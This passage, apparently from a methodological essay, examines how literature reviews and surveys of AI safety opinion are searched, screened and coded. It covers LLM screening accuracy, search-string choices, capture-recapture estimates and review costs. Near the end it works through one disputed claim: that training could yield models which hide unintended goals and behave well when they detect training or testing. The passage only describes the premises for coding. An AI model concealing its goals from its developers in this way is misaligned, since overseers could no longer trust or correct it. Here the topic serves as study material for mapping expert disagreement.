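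The interviews are more useful for explaining why published work may misrepresent opinion. Participants from leading AI companies said that colleagues and managers encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. One participant said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. If these two are right, some academics keep their worries out of their papers, and a review of journals will underestimate concern. Participants also said that believers tend to join the companies, and sceptics among them said that companies have investors to impress. Company staff and academics may therefore differ because of who chooses each job, as well as what they learn in it.

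Field's team used Claude to sort the participants' positions for the charts that compare companies with universities. Their published prompt included the type of organisation each person worked for. If Claude is biased towards labelling academics as sceptical, it could classify an ambiguous answer from a professor as doubt and the same answer from a company researcher as confidence, which would exaggerate the divide the charts show. Field and colleagues did not measure agreement between coders. There are only 25 transcripts, so a second person could code them all without knowing where anyone worked.

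The totals also need checking. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for themselves or governments. In the results, only 10 of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this, while 4 expected public release and 6 gave mixed answers. However, the prompt let Claude record "no clear position" and "uncertain/conditional", which many of the coding schemes for papers lacked.

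### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also asked experts to jointly summarise the evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The writers select literature by expert judgement rather than a registered search protocol, so the report is closer to a narrative review than a systematic one.

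The first full edition, from January 2025, set out the writers' criteria for sources: an original contribution, a clear account of methods and limitations, a fair discussion of objections, and influence in the scientific community. These criteria allow preprints and company reports, which many of the reviews of journals left out. But the last one favours well-known positions, and a new objection in a forum comment would have trouble meeting it.

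The International AI Safety Report records disagreement in prose. Its 2025 edition says that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This preserves differences that a median would hide, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view or whether the report's own contributors are divided in the same way. An anonymous poll of the contributors on each disputed question, printed beside the text, would at least show how they are divided.

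## How search, screening and coding choices change the result

Eight studies of AI safety writing and opinion made different choices at almost every step.

| Study | Sources | Cut-off | Unit of analysis | Stance recorded? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | Journals in three databases | August 2020 | Articles | No | Six categories of AGI risk in 16 articles |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* | Two databases, snowballing | November 2023 | Papers | No | Most of 383 papers deal with concrete problems |
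| Slattery and colleagues | Scopus, preprint servers, citations, recommendations | December 2025 | Entries in risk lists | No | 1,725 entries in 24 subdomains |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum, arXiv | March 2022 | Posts and papers | No | Five clusters of topics |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences | 2025 | Links between co-authors | No | 83.1% of links stay within safety or ethics |
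| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap* | Two ethics conferences, safety papers and preprints | October 2026 version | Papers, and codes within them | Yes | 95.4% of papers "disengaged", 1.36% of codings "contests" |
| Koçak and colleagues | One podcast | March 2026 | Conclusions and premises | Yes, as optimistic or pessimistic | 40% of root disagreements on existential risk are causal |
| Grace and colleagues | Questionnaire to AI authors | 2023 | People | Yes, as a probability | Median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment |

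Each row measures something different, so readers can't tell from the table how much any one choice affected the result. Finding out requires studies in which researchers varied a choice or tracked its effects, and most of those come from outside AI safety.

### Where the documents come from

In medicine, a planned search finds most of the good evidence. *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence* (Greenhalgh and Peacock, 2005) cites evidence that, for Cochrane reviews of treatments, four standard databases would have supplied most of the high-quality studies and searching 26 more added only 2.4%.

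They compared this with their own review of how innovations spread through healthcare organisations. It covered 13 research traditions, which used different concepts and kinds of evidence. They recorded how they had found each of the review's 495 sources.

| Route | Share of sources | Time per useful source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned search of 15 databases and 32 journals | 30% | 40 minutes in databases, 9 hours going through journals by hand |
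| Snowballing | 51% | 15 minutes when following citations forwards |
| Personal knowledge, contacts and chance | 24% | Little |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because the team found some sources by more than one route. The team learned of one major review from someone in a coffee queue who did not know about their project.

Greenhalgh and Peacock's audit is old and covers one review, but the result was similar for the AI Risk Repository, where 28% of documents came from the database search. Lists of AI risks also come from many fields with different vocabularies, so no single search string suits them all.

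Reviewers are advised to ask around and follow interesting references, but this advice needs a qualification when the subject is a dispute, because both methods favour the reviewer's own circle. If half of a corpus comes from following references (snowballing), the choice of starting papers may matter more than the search string. A reviewer can reduce this bias by starting from equal numbers of papers on each side and recording how each document was found.

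### Exact phrases or separate words

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues tested two search strings in May 2024. Each combined names for AI with words for large-scale harm. The looser string matched records containing both "existential" and "risk", for example, while the stricter one required the phrase "existential risk". Three reviewers screened titles from each database, newest first, and counted the relevant ones.

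| Database | Separate words | Exact phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 32 of 200 | 45 of 200 |
| Scopus | 22 of 200 | 47 of 200 |
| MyHein, a legal database | 10 of 78 | 51 of 176 |
| Relevant overall | 13.4% | 24.8% |

Uuk and colleagues chose the exact phrases, which saved them a lot of reading. But the test measured only how much of each result list was relevant, and not how many of the existing relevant documents each string found. Nearly every record that contains a phrase also contains its separate words, so the looser string should find almost everything the stricter one does, and more. (MyHein returned fewer records for the looser string, so it probably did not process that string as intended.)

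The stricter string can miss critics. An abstract on artificial intelligence that calls the risk of human extinction negligible matches the looser string, but it would need some other phrase to match the stricter one. The stricter string also seems to contain a mistake. The team's list of terms includes "extinction risk", but the printed string omits it and has "existential harm" twice.

### Language models as reviewers

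Language models could make wider searches practical by doing some of the screening, but the evidence on how well they screen is mixed. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) tested models on a subject the team knew well, the shift to more sustainable food systems. Two researchers independently rated 280 papers for relevance, from one to three stars, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). Agreement between people and models was lower still, with a kappa of 0.17 between one researcher and Claude and slightly below zero between the other researcher and ChatGPT.

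The researchers then agreed on the 31 most relevant papers. Claude's top 31 included only six of these, when two random selections would have shared three or four. Lahlou and colleagues had Claude write a review from each list, using the same prompt and without asking for a particular slant. Claude's selection led to a mainstream, politically neutral review. The researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, led to a critical review that stressed power and the legacy of colonialism.

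The critical review also left out 11 of its 31 papers and never explained the mainstream theory it criticised. One researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers.

These results are a warning for anyone mapping a dispute, because a reader who saw only one of the two reviews could easily have mistaken it for a neutral summary. But they do not show that the researchers chose better than Claude. The two researchers often disagreed with each other, and one of their criteria was originality, which may favour critics of the mainstream. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

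In medicine, models have done much better. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that screened 32,357 records from five reviews and found 96.7% of the relevant ones. Graduate-level researchers found 81.7%, and were about as good as the system at rejecting irrelevant records. The system then repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, where the original authors had found 64. After two people had checked its work, the new data changed whether a result was statistically significant in three of the reviews.

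Medical reviewers can often tell from an abstract whether a paper reports a trial of the right drug. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and models screen the same 1,131 titles and abstracts for research on what people's gaze means to others. This was harder because a paper could mention eye tracking throughout and still be irrelevant.

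| Who screened | Share of eligible records found |
|---|---|
| Review lead alone | 82.9% |
| Four assistants, each reading a different part | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 66.8% |
| Lead and assistants, keeping what either accepted | 98.1% |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 in batches, keeping what either accepted | 97.2% |

In a test by Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 screened records as well as one person when it received them in batches, and was nearly as useful as a second person. Running it took 12 to 24 minutes of human attention, while the lead reviewer spent almost 20 hours. But when they repeated the run, its decisions changed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones, even though the totals hardly changed.

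All these percentages are probably too high, because Figalová and colleagues checked eligibility only for records accepted in at least one of four screenings. The lead also made the final decisions on eligibility, which may make the lead's own screening look more accurate than it was.

A model can screen well despite a low kappa. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for one review. It agreed with the human coder on 86.40% of 8,277 records, accepting 91.18% of the relevant ones and rejecting 86.38% of the others. These figures imply that about 34 records were relevant. The model found 31 of them but also accepted about 1,120 irrelevant ones, so its kappa would be about 0.04. It would still have reduced the reading from 8,277 records to about 1,150 while missing three relevant ones. Kappa is a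 better guide for coding stance, where wrongly coding a paper as "contests" does as much harm as missing one that should have that code.

Good results for models should also be treated with some caution. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests from 229 studies. For 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report that they had chosen the test records before improving their prompts, so some may have adjusted a prompt to suit the same records they then tested it on.

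None of these studies is about AI risk, where judging relevance is more like it was in the gaze review than in a drug review. AI companies also have a stake in how dangerous people think their products are. A reviewer can check whether this affects screening by giving each model known papers from both sides and comparing how many it accepts from each side.

### One even split, four results

Suppose 100 researchers believe a claim about AI risk, 100 reject it, and the two groups tend to publish in different places. The numbers in the table are invented.

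| Where they have written about it | Believers | Sceptics | Believers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Preprints | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Forums | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Press | 15 | 45 | 25% |

Some people appear in several rows. The true share of believers is 50%, but four reviewers who each searched one kind of source, found everything in it and coded it perfectly could still report shares from 25% to 92%.

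Combining the sources does not solve the problem if the reviewer counts documents. Suppose each believer on the forums has written five posts, each sceptic there has written one, and everyone has written one text in each of the other places where they appear. There are then 385 texts by believers and 105 by sceptics, so believers account for 79%. Counting each author once is much more accurate. If 90 believers and 80 sceptics have published somewhere, the believers' share is 53%. The remaining error comes from the 30 people who have written nothing, and only a survey could reach them.

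Coding can distort the result as much as searching. In the climate study, volunteers reading abstracts found 59% as many endorsements and 31% as many rejections as the papers' own authors reported. If coders found positions at these rates in the journal articles in the table, they would record about 12 believers and 9 sceptics. This would turn a 60% majority of sceptics into a 57% majority of believers.

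### A fairer review of one question

A reviewer could account for these problems by starting with a single dispute, such as whether current training methods will produce AI that hides its aims. Some researchers think a capable model could learn to behave well during training and testing to protect goals its developers would otherwise remove. Others doubt that models have lasting goals, or expect training to correct the problem.

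This question is still too vague to code, because authors may be discussing today's models or far more capable ones, and may mean a single lie or years of concealment. The protocol could use a more precise claim: if companies continue to train models mainly by having them predict text and rewarding successful behaviour, at least one widely used model will persistently hide a goal that its developers did not intend. It could then list the claim's premises.

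1. Training gives models goals that persist from one situation to another.
2. Some of these goals differ from those the developers intended.
3. Models can tell when people are training or testing them.
4. Hiding such a goal helps a model keep it, and further training does not remove the habit.

One sceptic may reject the first premise and another only the fourth. Someone from each camp should approve the wording before the search begins.

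### Searching each kind of source

| Source | Where to look | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Two databases with separate words, then citations in both directions | After screening all results |
| Preprints | arXiv with the same words, then other papers by the authors found | After screening all results |
| Forums | Keywords, topic labels, links between posts, and comments | When 50 more relevant posts add no new reason |
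| Company pages | Research and safety pages of a fixed list of developers | After checking every item since a set date |
| Press, newsletters and podcasts | Search engines, and the websites of known critics | After 100 results, or later if the last page still has relevant ones |

*Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) covers how to search for the kinds of source in the last three rows. It was written for software engineering, where much practical knowledge appears in blogs and talks. It recommends using search engines, specialised websites and links to pages already found, and asking people directly.

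Reviewers can stop searching when new sources add no new ideas, after a fixed number of results, or after extracting all the evidence. In one review on automated software testing, Google returned 1,330,000 results. The reviewers checked the first 100 and continued if the last page still had something relevant.

Stopping a search when no new ideas appear works for listing arguments, but not for counting the people who hold them. If the search stops after a fixed number of results, the search engine's ranking determines which sources are included, and this could leave out a little-known critic. The review should therefore report results separately for each kind of source, as well as combined.

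### Judging forum posts

Garousi and colleagues also provide a 20-item checklist for judging the quality of grey literature. Each item is worth up to one point, and they mention 10 points as a possible threshold for including a source. Some items would suit any text, such as whether it has a clear aim and states its limits. Others measure the source's standing. White papers, government reports and books get a full point for the type of outlet, news articles get half a point, and blog posts and tweets get none. Sources also earn points for a reputable publisher, an author at a reputable organisation, and citations, links, shares and comments.

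People who argue about AI safety disagree about which publishers and organisations are reputable. An alignment researcher may trust the Alignment Forum's contributors more than the referees of an average journal, while a critic may see the forum as a circle of people who approve of each other's posts. The checklist gives a company's white paper a full point for its outlet and an independent researcher's post on the same experiment none. The company may have a product to sell, but the checklist can deduct only one point for that vested interest.

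This objection is strong in principle, but a threshold of 10 points would exclude few serious posts. A post could lose every point for outlet, publisher, affiliation and impact and still score 16. Garousi and colleagues scored five sources as examples, including a blog post that got 13. The bias would matter more if a reviewer used the scores to weight the arguments.

Arguments and experiments also need different standards. Garousi and colleagues wanted to collect practical experience, so they cared whether an author had tested software. But an argument can be sound whoever makes it, so the review could accept any text that addresses the claim, gives a reason, and has a date and an identifiable author, even if that author uses a consistent pseudonym. If a post reports an experiment, the reviewers should also record whether it describes the method well enough for others to repeat the experiment.

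Coders could still fill in the checklist without using it to exclude anything. A reader who trusts only peer-reviewed papers could then filter the results and see which arguments disappear.

### Estimating what the searches missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many documents the searches missed. It comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Suppose that two searches find 60 and 50 relevant documents, and that 20 documents are in both sets. The second search found a third of the first search's 60 documents. If it also found a third of all relevant documents, there must be 150 of them:

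total = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two searches together found 90 different documents (60 + 50 − 20), so about 60 are missing.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend this for all systematic literature searches. They looked for clinical trials in a diabetes journal, once through the medical database Medline and once by hand, and estimated that the two searches together had missed only 2 of 160. They also give a formula that is more accurate for small samples:

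total = (60 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 147

Their method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 109 to 186 for this example, so the searches could have missed between 19 and 96 documents.

Even this wide range holds only if the searches are independent, so that finding a document in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other. Prominent papers break this rule because they are easy to find by any route. Suppose that there are really 300 relevant documents, 100 of them prominent and 200 obscure:

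- One search finds 50 prominent and 10 obscure documents, for a total of 60.
- The other finds 40 prominent and 10 obscure documents, for a total of 50.
- If the searches are otherwise independent, they share about 20 documents, nearly all of them prominent.

The formula again gives about 150, half the true number. If sceptics wrote most of the obscure documents, the review will under-represent them, and the estimate will not show this.

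Searching different kinds of source causes the opposite error. If a journal search finds 60 documents, a forum search finds 50 and only 2 are in both, the formula gives 1,500. The overlap is small because few people publish the same text in both places, so the estimate is too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Reviewers should therefore compare two searches of the same kind of source, such as a keyword search of the Alignment Forum and a search that follows links between its posts.

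A third search lets reviewers test whether the other two are independent, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. Poorolajal, Haghdoost and colleagues (2010), in *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias*, used three in a review of hepatitis B vaccination: databases, reference lists, and a combination of personal contacts and conference records. They found 34 studies and estimated that 5 were missing, but the estimate varied with the assumptions about how the sources depend on each other. Most of the statistical models they tried put the number missing between 3 and 7, but two gave an infinite number.

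A review of hidden aims in AI might include few sceptical documents. A high estimate of how many documents the search missed would be a good reason to keep searching, but a low one would not prove that the search was complete.

A simpler check does not require independence. Lahlou and colleagues' first author withheld a relevant theory outside the mainstream from the others to see whether their search would find it, and it did not. For the AI review, people from each camp could give an outsider a sealed list of 20 essential texts before the search begins. If the search finds 18 of the worried camp's texts but only 9 of the sceptics', the reviewers will know they have to look elsewhere for sceptical work.

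### Screening and coding with both camps

A person and a language model could each screen every title and abstract, and the review could keep every record that either accepts. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models* (2026) proposes that people decide only the cases on which three models disagree, to reduce their work. This is riskier for a disputed subject because the models may all wrongly reject the same kind of paper. A person should at least read a random sample of the records that all three reject.

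Two coders, one who finds the claim plausible and one who doubts it, would then read each included text in full. For each premise, they would copy the relevant passage and record whether the text endorses, qualifies, contests or only describes the premise, or is too unclear to code. Coders who disagree about the claim are less likely to misread a text in the same way, and differences between their codes help identify ambiguous passages.

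The review should report kappa for each stance, calculated before the coders discuss their differences, and mark passages as disputed if the coders still disagree afterwards. Partisan coders may be stubborn, so a somewhat lower kappa than usual would not necessarily mean worse labels.

Authors would then check the codes that reviewers gave their papers. Few authors returned the questionnaires in the bioethics review of reasons, so the form should be short, with a one-sentence summary of the author's position, the relevant passage and the proposed code. Some authors will have changed their minds since they wrote the text, and others may want to sound more moderate, so the review should keep the original code and publish any correction next to it.

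### Counting authors and updating the review

Each author should count once per premise, with their latest stated position and its date. Several versions of one argument should be a single entry. Garousi and colleagues mention a review that treated the peer-reviewed version as the main one. For arguments, the fullest version is better, because a page limit may have forced the author to cut reasoning. A joint paper should count only for those co-authors who confirm the position or have stated it elsewhere.

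New experiments on whether models hide their aims could change opinions quickly. The reviewers could therefore repeat the searches every six months and keep the older positions, so that readers can see who has changed their mind. In *Use of a search summary table to improve systematic review search methods*, Bethel, Rogers and Abbott (2021) suggest publishing a table of the databases and other methods used and where the included articles came from. The table would also help the reviewers drop searches that find nothing new.

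### What it would cost

In the gaze review, people screened about 42 to 58 records an hour, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose the searches for the AI question return 6,000 records and 300 texts qualify.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by one person, with a model as second screener | 50 records an hour | 120 |
| Coding by two people | 1.5 hours per text for each coder | 900 |
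| Searching, writing to authors and settling disputes | A guess | 300 |
| Total | | 1,320 |

This is about eight months of full-time work for one person, on a single question. Having a second person screen the records would add only 120 hours, so using a model for that job would save at most that much. Most of the time goes into coding. A model could draft the codes, but people would still have to check them against the texts, and the eight hours of repairs to Claude's review suggest that checking can take up much of the time saved.

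Reviewers can save more time by not counting authors. If they only want a list of reasons, they can stop coding when further texts add no new ones. If that happens after 100 texts, they save 600 hours. A company that wants to test its models for hidden aims would lose little by this, because it needs to know which premises people dispute, not how many people dispute them.
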